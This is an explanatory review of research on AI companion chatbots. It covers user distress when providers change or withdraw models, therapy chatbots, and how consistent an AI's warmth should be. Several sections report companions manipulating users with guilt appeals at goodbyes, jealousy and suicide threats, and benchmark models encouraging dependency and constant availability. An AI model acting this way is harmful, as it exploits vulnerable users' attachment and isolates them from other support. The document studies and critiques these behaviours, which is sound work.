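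The groups did not differ significantly in mindfulness, emotion regulation or mood, but each had only about 15 students, so the trial could have missed all but large effects. Students' messages to the DBT chatbot became more positive than those to the general one, but the students' own mood ratings showed no such difference. A chatbot that assessed how a patient was doing from her words alone could therefore easily be wrong.

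In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 language models to recommend treatments for 19 cases, including borderline personality disorder. They varied whether a clinician, a relative or the person affected described the case. Many models gave clinicians a professional consultation but gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. Each prompt was a single question, so the audit doesn't show how a model would respond to a patient who repeatedly asks for reassurance.

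The Girona trial would come much closer. The protocol, a final-year degree project at the University of Girona, proposes recruiting adults aged 18 to 45 with the disorder from seven mental health centers. All would get their usual treatment, and half would also get a chatbot offering emotional support and crisis strategies. The chatbot would draw on DBT and on mentalization-based treatment, which helps people understand what they and others are thinking and feeling. The main aim is to reduce psychiatric emergency visits. The protocol is only a plan and has no results.

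Emergency visits could fall because patients had learned to get through a crisis, which would be good news. They could also fall because patients were asking the chatbot for the reassurance they used to get at the hospital, or because patients who needed a doctor stayed at home. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could track self-harm and suicide attempts, and check whether patients turned to the chatbot less often as their skills improved.

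## What happens when the AI is inconsistent

One of the Swedish psychologists asked what would happen to patients who lost an outside helper they had come to rely on. Many users of companion chatbots have already had such a loss, because companies keep changing the chatbots or shutting them down. These events are some of the best evidence of what consistency means to users.

An AI can be inconsistent in two ways. Its provider may change it, for example by replacing the model. Or, even without such a change, the AI may act like an insecure partner, pleading with the user one minute and accusing her the next.

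### Thirty disruptions

A disruption is a change by the provider that alters or ends a user's relationship with an AI. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) lists 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 cases, the provider withdrew a service, a character or a model. Seven limited how much people could chat or how much of their history they could see, as when the app Chai experimented with showing only the last 14 days. Five narrowed what people could discuss or role-play. The rest changed the underlying model, removed a feature or closed one way of reaching the AI. Half of the 30 happened at least partly because of safety concerns, regulation or another company's rules.

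The researchers then looked at Reddit forums devoted to these platforms. Nineteen of the events had a clear date and enough discussion to analyze, with about 7.1 million posts and comments. Software flagged those that seemed to express anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers also used a word list to measure how intense and how positive the language of grief was.

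Simply comparing posts before and after an event could mislead, because a forum may already have been getting gloomier. An interrupted time series takes this into account. The researchers estimated each forum's trend over the 90 days before a disruption, extended it, and measured how far the following two weeks departed from it. In simplified form, the model was:

expected level on day *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + (*θ* + *ψt*, from day 0 onward)

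Here *a* is the forum's usual level and *b* is its existing trend. *c* adjusts for changes over the same days in three other forums (about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa), so that the effect of bad news across all of Reddit isn't mistaken for an effect of the disruption. *θ* is the sudden jump on the day of the disruption, and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend afterward.

The table gives the jumps as changes in odds. The last two columns compare events that differed in how much of the relationship the provider removed and in whether it offered practical help, such as a way to export old chats.

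| What posts expressed | Rise after an average disruption | Extra rise if the provider removed or severely restricted part of the relationship | Extra rise if users got no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear difference |
| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear rise | 35.2% | 49.2% |
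| Depression | No clear rise | 9.7% | 7.7% |

Grief language also became more intense, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These relative changes can be small in absolute terms. If 2 in every 100 posts had expressed anxiety before a disruption, a 10.1% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2 in 100.

Some estimates are also quite uncertain. The change in suicidal expression after an average disruption could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. There is stronger evidence that it rose more when providers removed part of the relationship, although that difference could be anywhere from 10% to 91%. Stress and anxiety tended to fade over the two weeks, especially after the more severe disruptions.

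The study measured communities' language and can't show how many people became ill. A forum could become more anxious because its regular members felt worse, or because upset people posted more than usual. The software may also have misclassified some grief as suicidal thinking, because it relied on words and short phrases. Do and colleagues cite a study by Jaime Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who often described their loss as a death. Someone angry that a company had "killed" her companion might have looked suicidal.

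The choice of events may also exaggerate the typical reaction. The researchers included changes short of a complete loss of access only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, so they probably left out many smaller changes that caused little distress.

### Whether a warning helps

A user who knows that her AI companion will disappear next week can save their chats and say goodbye. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others (2026) in which an immersive conversation with an AI ended after a warning for some people and suddenly for others. Those who got the warning felt less loss, and the difference was greater among people who were more attached to the AI.

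The Reddit data don't clearly show the same benefit. Poor communication made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, though it may have made depression worse over the next two weeks. This may be because the researchers classed notice only as adequate or inadequate, without separating a week's warning from several months'. Another possible reason is that the experiment ended a conversation, whereas Soulmate's users had about a week to prepare for losing a relationship.

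Practical help, such as saved chats or temporary access to an old model, was more clearly linked to how lonely people sounded, perhaps because it let users keep part of what they valued. But only eight of the 30 disruptions came with such help, and the companies that offered it may have differed in other ways. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships should end.

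### Grief for Replika and GPT-4o

In February 2023, after an order from an Italian regulator, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Companions that had welcomed a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts grew by 11 percentage points. It had hardly changed at the same time a year earlier, and it fell slightly after a later Replika update, so users weren't just reacting to updates in general.

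Users could still have most ordinary conversations with their companions. The researchers think people grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same individual. They cite research in which people saw changes in someone's morality or personality as a bigger threat to identity than lost memories. If people judge chatbots the same way, even a companion that remembers every conversation could feel like a stranger once it starts rejecting the user.

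In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things forever. On a 100-point scale, they rated how much they would mourn at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favorite app as by losing their Replika, so mourning seems to be more than strong disappointment. But the participants came from Replika's official communities, whose members may be unusually devoted, and people can be wrong about how they would feel.

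A later version of this research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, compares Replika's update with ChatGPT's change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025. As De Freitas summarizes it, both changes angered users, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show these signs and to want the old version back. Replika users may also have been sadder because their loss lasted longer. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, while Replika took more than a month to restore erotic role-play, and only for existing users.

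Some people who protested against losing GPT-4o were grieving, while others had practical complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model, and 13% discussed relying on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", while a creative professional complained that losing the model without notice hurt business.

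Many users also objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", one wrote. Lai argues that taking away this choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to join a public campaign, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One man had spent months building a romantic persona on ChatGPT. He said the loss of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her on another platform but got only "a xerox of a Xerox".

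### Whether newer GPT models lost their empathy

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and the protests resumed. Many users said newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by giving three OpenAI models the same scripted messages in 14 emotional situations, such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. They ran each conversation five times per model, and an AI judge scored all 2,100 replies.

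Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding advice that should come from a professional (9.28 compared with 9.70). In a conversation in which a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The researchers considered this result the most critical for safety.

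Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled safety for a loss of empathy. Their test included no users, so it doesn't establish this. It also used GPT-5-mini instead of the full GPT-5, and the AI judge came from the first author's company and was not checked against human ratings. Most empathy scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show.

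Users may also have meant something other than expressed sympathy when they spoke of empathy. The man who lost his persona missed her way of talking and their shared history. A new model could express just as much sympathy without sounding anything like her.

But if the scores are roughly right, a model that users found warmer was worse at detecting that a teenager was in danger. An update can therefore make the AI safer for people while breaking the continuity they value.

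### Companions that plead and get jealous

Some AI companions seem insecure from the start. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges. Across 1,200 goodbyes, 37% of the apps' responses were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. One response was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave".

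The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast. De Freitas reports that the other five all used such tactics. These appeals came after only four exchanges, so they can't have depended on a long relationship with the user.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative chatbot replies to a goodbye increased people's activity in the chat afterward by up to 14 times. That figure may sound more dramatic than it is, since people normally write very little after saying goodbye. Some stayed because they were curious, and others because they were angry and wanted to answer back, but enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others.

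Only 11.5% of conversations in Flourish's data included a farewell, but the share was much higher in long conversations. Guilt appeals that respond to a goodbye may therefore mostly reach the people who are already most involved.

The young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described similar behavior in longer relationships. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and reassurance never satisfied him. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it worried aloud that he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. Another woman's companion was so jealous of her human boyfriend that she started calling him her best friend. When a third woman tried to leave a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself.

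One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. She used up her free messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more. The company made money when the relationship went badly, whether or not it planned this.

Some companions act jealous without a company having decided they should. Another user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Some people seek out this kind of drama, and Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". In the theoretical paper *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), Knox, Bradford and colleagues suggest that models may also pick up jealousy from fiction and online posts in their training data, or from training that rewards longer conversations. They present these as hypotheses for others to test.

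General-purpose chatbots can also be hard to leave, though usually in a milder way. A participant in a study by Vecchione and colleagues told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it still replied to say it wouldn't bother her.

An AI companion that acts insecure could lose much of its appeal for someone with attachment anxiety. The woman who keeps texting her boyfriend might turn to an AI because it never makes her wonder where she stands. If it then asks her to prove her love, she may worry about that relationship too. De Freitas suggests that abrupt updates could also make people anxious by making support unreliable. Researchers could test this by measuring users' attachment anxiety before and after an update.

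### Whether unpredictable warmth strengthens attachment

In learning experiments, pigeons that were fed only occasionally and unpredictably for pecking a button keep pecking much longer after the food stops than pigeons that were fed for every peck. Psychologists call this unpredictable pattern of reward intermittent reinforcement, and people often use it to explain why gamblers keep playing slot machines. By analogy, an AI companion that is loving one night and cold the next might be harder to leave than one that is always loving.

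The electric shock experiment gives this idea some support, because unreliable helpers held people's attention even though people liked them less. But unpredictability isn't necessary for attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew sadder about parting from warm chatbots whose manner hardly varied.

None of the chatbot studies discussed so far randomly varied how predictable a chatbot's warmth was. The closest they come is Keeman and Keeman's suggestion that GPT-4o was popular because its replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's, so users remembered a few moments of unusual understanding and forgot the mediocre replies. GPT-5-mini was more reliable and may have seemed mechanical as a result.

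Their data give this idea little support. GPT-4o varied much more than GPT-5-mini in recognizing crises, but only slightly more in empathy. The third model they tested, o4-mini, varied more in empathy than either and drew no comparable protest. They reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which is reasonable but leaves the idea untested.

A direct test could compare three groups of users over a month. One group would get warm replies on a predictable schedule, the second would get the same number at random, and the third would get a warm reply every time. All the chatbots would then become neutral. If intermittent warmth affects people as intermittent food affects pigeons, the random group should keep coming back longest. The researchers should also ask users how much they liked the chatbot, since people can keep returning to a companion that makes them unhappy.

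### What distress after a loss can show

People are often upset when they lose an AI that behaved consistently. Their distress is good evidence that they relied on it, but doesn't show whether relying on it was good for them. Someone may be miserable for two weeks after losing something helpful, such as a hearing aid, or giving up something harmful, such as cigarettes.

Knox and colleagues say a companion harms someone if they are worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Studies of disruptions compare users just before a loss with the same communities just after it. This comparison doesn't show how those users would have fared if they had never had the companion.

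Suppose the widower's app shuts down and he is miserable for two weeks. He may have had nobody else to talk to in the evenings, or he may have stopped calling his daughter because the chatbot was easier, and now find it awkward to start again. His Reddit posts could look the same either way.

We could learn more from what he does over the next few months. If he starts calling his daughter more often than he did while he had the app, and feels better for it, the chatbot had probably been taking her place. If his evenings stay empty and he remains lonely, it was more likely giving him company he couldn't get elsewhere. Do and colleagues followed the forums for only 14 days after each disruption, which is too short a period to tell which of these happened.

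## How much consistency alignment should aim for

A provider that never disrupted a relationship would still have to decide how its AI should behave within one. That decision is part of alignment, the work of making an AI act as people intend and value. It is hard for a general-purpose model, because the same model answers lonely widowers, socially anxious students and people with borderline personality disorder, usually without knowing which of them is writing. Developers could aim for any of four things:

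- the same warm response to everyone
- deliberate friction or variation, so that the AI resembles people
- fixed principles, with responses fitted to the situation
- settings that the user or a clinician chooses

Suppose a man texts a close friend at five in the afternoon. She usually answers within the hour, but this time she doesn't, and by eleven he has asked an AI eight times whether she hates him. Each time it has told him that she is probably busy, and his relief has been shorter each time. When he asks again, the AI knows no more about the friend than it did at the start, so a ninth answer can't tell him anything the first one didn't.

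### The same warmth for everyone

An AI with this target would tell him once more, as kindly as before, that she is probably busy.

The best reason to build a uniformly warm AI is that it doesn't have to guess anything about the user. Models that adjust their advice to the user can get it badly wrong, as when they advised autistic users to turn down invitations. Uniform warmth avoids this kind of mistake, and developers can easily test for that warmth. People also feel real relief after a chat, and at eleven at night a user may have no other way to get it.

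But eight rounds of reassurance haven't helped him, and a ninth is likely to be accommodation. Warmth may also have drawbacks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer chatbots made people more attached without improving their emotional or social health. Maurich Novelli and colleagues argue that designs suggesting warmth and personality encourage users to treat a chatbot as a social being, which blurs the distinction between a tool and a companion.

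A defender of consistency could reply that warmth is a matter of tone, so the AI could be just as gentle while admitting that it doesn't know what the user's friend is thinking. That seems right, and it is a good argument for a consistent tone. But the AI would no longer give everyone the same response, because what it told this user would depend on what had already happened that evening.

### An AI that is more like people

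A human friend who got nine of these messages would probably have stopped answering by now, or told him to go to bed. An AI could imitate this by waiting twenty minutes to reply, or by sounding tired of the subject. If Anat Perry is right that people learn from social friction, this might teach him something about how his questions affect others. People also wouldn't seem worse by comparison if AI were no easier to deal with.

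But he is already struggling with one silence, and a slow or curt AI would give him another. Like the unreliable helpers in the electric shock experiment, it might hold his attention more, so that he checks two conversations instead of one. The AI would also be pretending, because it doesn't get tired.

Most people who call for friction want something more predictable than moodiness. Olson (2025), a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argued that GPT-5 should interrupt its most meaningful conversations with nudges and remind users it is a bot. Ma and colleagues propose "beneficial friction" because ChatGPT can take over so much planning and organizing that autistic users may lose practice doing it themselves. An AI can add this kind of friction for a stated reason and in the same way every time. For example, it could ask the man for his own best guess about why his friend is silent before offering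 one.

Even predictable friction could backfire. The man knows he is talking to a bot, and a reminder at eleven at night might sound like an attempt to get rid of him. Neither Olson's opinion column nor Ma and colleagues' analysis of social media posts tested whether friction helps.

### Fixed principles with fitted responses

An AI can also change its reply because the situation has changed. Suppose it cares about how the man will feel tomorrow as well as tonight, and doesn't claim to know more than it does. When he first asks, these principles lead it to comfort him and suggest a few likely reasons for the silence. By the ninth message, the same principles might lead it to say that waiting like this is miserable, that it can't know what his friend thinks, and that its answers seem to be helping for less and less time. It could then ask whether anything has happened since the afternoon,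 and help him decide when to text her again and how to spend the time until he falls asleep.

This is roughly how a good DBT therapist works, and it lets one model serve people with very different needs. It also doesn't require the AI to be cold.

But he may not experience it as consistent. He sees only the replies, in which the AI comforted him eight times and then stopped. Someone afraid of rejection could easily take this badly. The AI can reduce the risk by explaining the change and by making it gradually from about the third message instead of suddenly at the ninth. It will also have to recognize what he gets from sending the messages, which is harder.

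### Settings that people choose for themselves

By the next morning, the man may be better placed than any model to say what would have helped him. He could tell the AI to help him do something else whenever he asks for reassurance a third time. If he has a therapist, they could agree on this instruction.

Choice also makes sense because people want different things. The autistic adults who read models' advice about invitations disagreed about whether caution was insulting or considerate, so no single default would have suited them all. In February 2025, OpenAI described a warm, empathetic default style that users and developers could adapt, and they can still change most of the defaults in its latest rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

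One objection is that he can change the setting back at five past eleven. People in the sycophancy experiments rated flattering answers more highly, so many users might choose an AI that always reassures them, and developers would end up with uniformly warm AIs after all. Most people in his position also have no clinician to help them choose.

Developers could let users tighten a setting immediately but make them wait until the next day to loosen it, as some gambling sites do with deposit limits. The delay would protect choices users made when they were calm, though they could still open a different chatbot. Settings seem most suitable for things like warmth, response length and bluntness. If users could also switch off the AI's honesty, they would have no reason to trust its reassurance.

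### When the AI can't tell what a request is for

The hardest objection to fitted responses is that, as in DBT, the same words can serve different purposes. The man may be stuck in a loop of asking and feeling briefly better. Or his friend may have told him that afternoon that she never wanted to see him again, and he hasn't managed to tell the AI yet. He may even be thinking about suicide, and asking may be as close as he can come to mentioning it.

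An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the AI's guess. Suppose 100 people send a ninth message like his. More reassurance would feed the loop for 80 of them, while the other 20 need comfort for some other reason. The table compares two fixed rules with an AI that guesses correctly 75% of the time in both groups. The last column counts denying comfort to someone who needs it as five times as bad as giving unnecessary reassurance.

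| What the AI does | People it fails | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always reassures | 80 | 80 |
| Never reassures | 20 | 100 |
| Guesses, and is right 75% of the time | 25 | 45 |

If all mistakes were equally bad, the guessing AI would do worse than one that never reassured anybody, and it would need to be right more than 80% of the time to do better. If wrongly withholding reassurance is five times as bad as wrongly giving it, the guessing AI does better than always or never reassuring if it is right more than about 56% of the time. So the case for fitting responses to each request depends on how accurately models can judge requests and how bad each kind of mistake is.

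Memory would show the AI how often he asks, but not why. It could make the AI's guess worse if an old note that he is anxious led it to dismiss a well-founded worry as a symptom. OpenAI's latest guidance covers this risk in general terms. According to the summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it tells the model to use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it.

The AI could also ask the user, though current models don't do this very often. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54 simulated messages about everyday emotional difficulties. The models acknowledged or validated the person's experience in 89.5% of replies and interpreted the person's emotions in 67.3%, but asked a question or invited the person to reflect in only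 35.2%.

The differences between models suggest that developers can change how often a model invites reflection. Claude did so in about two-thirds of its replies, and Gemini in fewer than a tenth. However, each conversation was one message and one reply, and the researchers left out anything high-risk, so the study can't show whether a question would help after eight rounds of reassurance. The man might not know why he keeps asking, or might say whatever gets him another comforting answer. Still, "Has something happened since you first asked?" would take him little effort to answer, and his answer could change what the AI ought to do.

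A clinician who knew his history could judge the purpose much better than the AI. But the clinician will be asleep at eleven and might not see the conversation until the following week. Professional oversight is therefore more useful for setting a plan in advance and noticing afterward that it isn't working. Oversight also means someone reads his private messages, which he may not want.

None of these would make the guess reliable, so the AI should prefer replies that do little harm if the guess is wrong. Asking whether he is safe and helping him plan the next hour would comfort him if he has had bad news, without feeding a loop.

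### Whether constant availability is the problem

De Freitas and the Swedish psychologists disagree about the more basic question of whether it is good that the AI is available every time the user asks.

De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can be good for people, so he doesn't think designers should try to prevent it. He would keep consistent availability, validation and empathy, which he thinks support a secure attachment. He would remove what makes the attachment insecure, such as abrupt updates and erratic responses to a crisis, as well as guilt appeals and other tactics that exploit people's urge to look after the AI. However, the psychologists in Liljedahl and colleagues' study worried about consistent availability, because a patient who can always ask for help may never learn to manage without it.

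De Freitas writes about users of AI companions in general, while the psychologists treat people with borderline personality disorder. They also differ on what reliable help does. If it works as a secure base, someone who knows that the AI will answer should need to ask less often, but if each answer rewards the question, they should ask more. A man on his ninth message better fits what the psychologists expect, though plenty of other people may ask once, feel better and go to sleep.

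De Freitas also suggests a cause of substitution other than availability, which is redirected care. He predicts that guilt and a sense of duty toward a companion will help explain the link between using one and spending less time with people, even after researchers account for the comfort it gives. If he is right, removing guilt appeals might protect friendships without limiting when the AI is available. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

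A general-purpose AI could accommodate much of both views by answering at any hour but not always giving the answer the user wants. A therapist who objects to constant help, even good help, would still object. For people in treatment, it seems reasonable to let the patient and therapist agree on limits. For everyone else, the evidence against constant availability is too limited to justify turning away someone who has nobody else awake to talk to.

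### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document about how their models should behave, and neither company asks its models to respond to everyone the same way.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic comes close to asking for fixed principles and responses that fit the situation. It wants its model Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while keeping the same values and personality. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that it cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being", partly because these may affect the model's judgment and safety.

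Anthropic wants people to come back to Claude because it does them good, as a trusted friend does, and not because they feel compelled to. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who depends on it, but should also help the person find support elsewhere. For the man with the silent friend, this raises the question of whether he would be glad the next day that he had asked nine times.

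In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style so that the model can adapt its style to each person's preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

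In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which told the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Neither users nor developers could override that section. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also states that the company aims to benefit users, not to increase revenue or keep people on its products when this does them no good.

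These aims can conflict with letting people decide for themselves. The man is an adult who has asked a question, and an AI that decides he has had enough reassurance may be treating him like a child. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" is substituting its own judgment for the person's. In OpenAI's example, someone is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that they might regret it, but shouldn't act as though they had already decided not to send it.

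By that standard, if the AI concludes that the man is in a loop, it should tell him so and let him disagree, rather than quietly giving him vaguer answers. If he still wants an answer, it should honestly say that it doesn't know but thinks hatred is unlikely. It can say this in one sentence, without presenting it as new. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer' when asked*, OpenAI took a similar position on a different relationship question, saying ChatGPT shouldn't decide for someone whether to break up with a boyfriend.

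Always reassuring him wouldn't be neutral either, because he could come to trust the AI's opinion of his friend more than his own. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find out how often AI undermines people's judgment about their beliefs, values or actions, and reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. So both a paternalistic AI and a compliant one can weaken someone's judgment, and the best protection against either seems to be for the AI to be open about what it is doing.

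Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user's ninth request for reassurance might be a more useful example, since sensible people disagree about how to answer it.

A model may not follow the principles its developer publishes. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin reports. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how models should behave, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

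### Testing models over many messages

A model can follow its principles in one reply and abandon them by the tenth. *CoMPASS*, a benchmark published in November 2026 by Singh, Keavney and colleagues, tests whether this happens as a user gradually becomes attached. The paper also describes an earlier test by Ibrahim and others that used five-exchange conversations. For 9 of the 14 humanlike behaviors in that test, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening exchange, so a single-message test would have missed them.

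In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four users: a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer or a recently widowed retiree. Each user begins with something ordinary, such as a question about homework. Over up to 12 exchanges, the user then treats the AI more and more like a person, grows attached to it, becomes dependent on it, or does all three. In a control condition, the user does none of these. The researchers ran five conversations for every combination of user, condition and model, 800 in all.

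Two other AI judges, a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on seven signals. A score of 0 meant the model kept a boundary, 1 was neutral, 2 was mildly reinforcing and 3 was actively reinforcing. The table gives the Claude judge's average scores across all five conditions.

| Model | Accepting a humanlike role | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
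| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Models from the same company scored similarly, and smaller models weren't consistently worse than larger ones. Singh and colleagues infer that training choices matter more than size, which would mean companies can address the problem.

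Score changes during a conversation are the best measure here of consistency of principle. When the user escalated in all three ways at once, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting a humanlike role rose by about a third of a point with each exchange, while the scores of GPT-5 and both Claude models hardly changed. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments", offering constant availability as a reason not to ask anyone else.

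One of the seven signals, whether a model takes part in repeated cycles of reassurance, fits the man with the silent friend almost exactly. Both Claude models did worse on this signal than on any other (0.76 for Sonnet and 0.46 for Haiku). These scores are still better than neutral, and the scoring rules gave ordinary empathy toward a distressed user a 1 instead of a 0. The judges also agreed only weakly on this signal (a correlation of 0.48), so it seems that even AI judges have trouble telling comfort from a reassurance loop.

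The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, so the Claude judge is unlikely to have simply favored its own family. They agreed much less on the size of the differences. The Claude judge scored the worst model about seven times as high as the best, while GPT-5.2 scored it 2.4 times as high. Their scores also led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons between one kind of pressure and the control condition. No human rated the conversations to settle these disagreements, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

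Real relationships with chatbots last far longer than 12 exchanges. In one trial run of 36 exchanges, the older Grok called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for it. However, the researchers told the simulated users to keep escalating whatever the AI replied and never to take its advice to heart. The benchmark can therefore show whether a model gives in, but not whether its answers would help a person who could listen. It also tested models that were available for free in April 2026, and companies have since released newer ones.

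### A target for each kind of consistency

For a general-purpose model, keeping principles fixed while adapting responses seems the best of the four targets, with settings that users and clinicians can adjust where people's needs differ. The strength column rates the evidence for each suggestion.

| Kind of consistency | Suggested target | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | Keep a calm, recognizable tone with moderate warmth that users can adjust. Don't simulate moods. | Autistic children looked away more from a less predictable robot. Warmer chatbots increased attachment without improving health. | Weak. The robot study had 24 children, and the chatbot trial varied warmth, not steadiness. |
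| Principle | Apply the same standards to the first message and the ninth, and explain why the reply has changed. | Sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair relationships. In CoMPASS, some models gave way as users escalated. | Moderate against automatic agreement. Weak for fitted responses, which no trial has compared with uniform ones. |
| Constant availability | Keep it, but don't discourage people from leaving or from asking others. Let patients and therapists agree on limits. | Chats bring brief relief from loneliness. The Swedish psychologists feared dependence. | Weak. None of the trials varied availability alone. |
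| Nonjudgment | Never mock or punish the user, but disagree when there is reason to. | Autistic people improved with Noora, which corrects their replies. Sycophancy experiments show the cost of constant approval. | Weak to moderate. Noora's trial didn't test the corrections separately. |
| Continuity | Avoid abrupt changes. Give notice, saved chats and temporary access to the old model when a change is necessary. | Distress rose in users' forums after disruptions, and loneliness rose more when companies gave no practical help. | Moderate that disruptions cause distress. Weaker that notice or practical help reduces it. |
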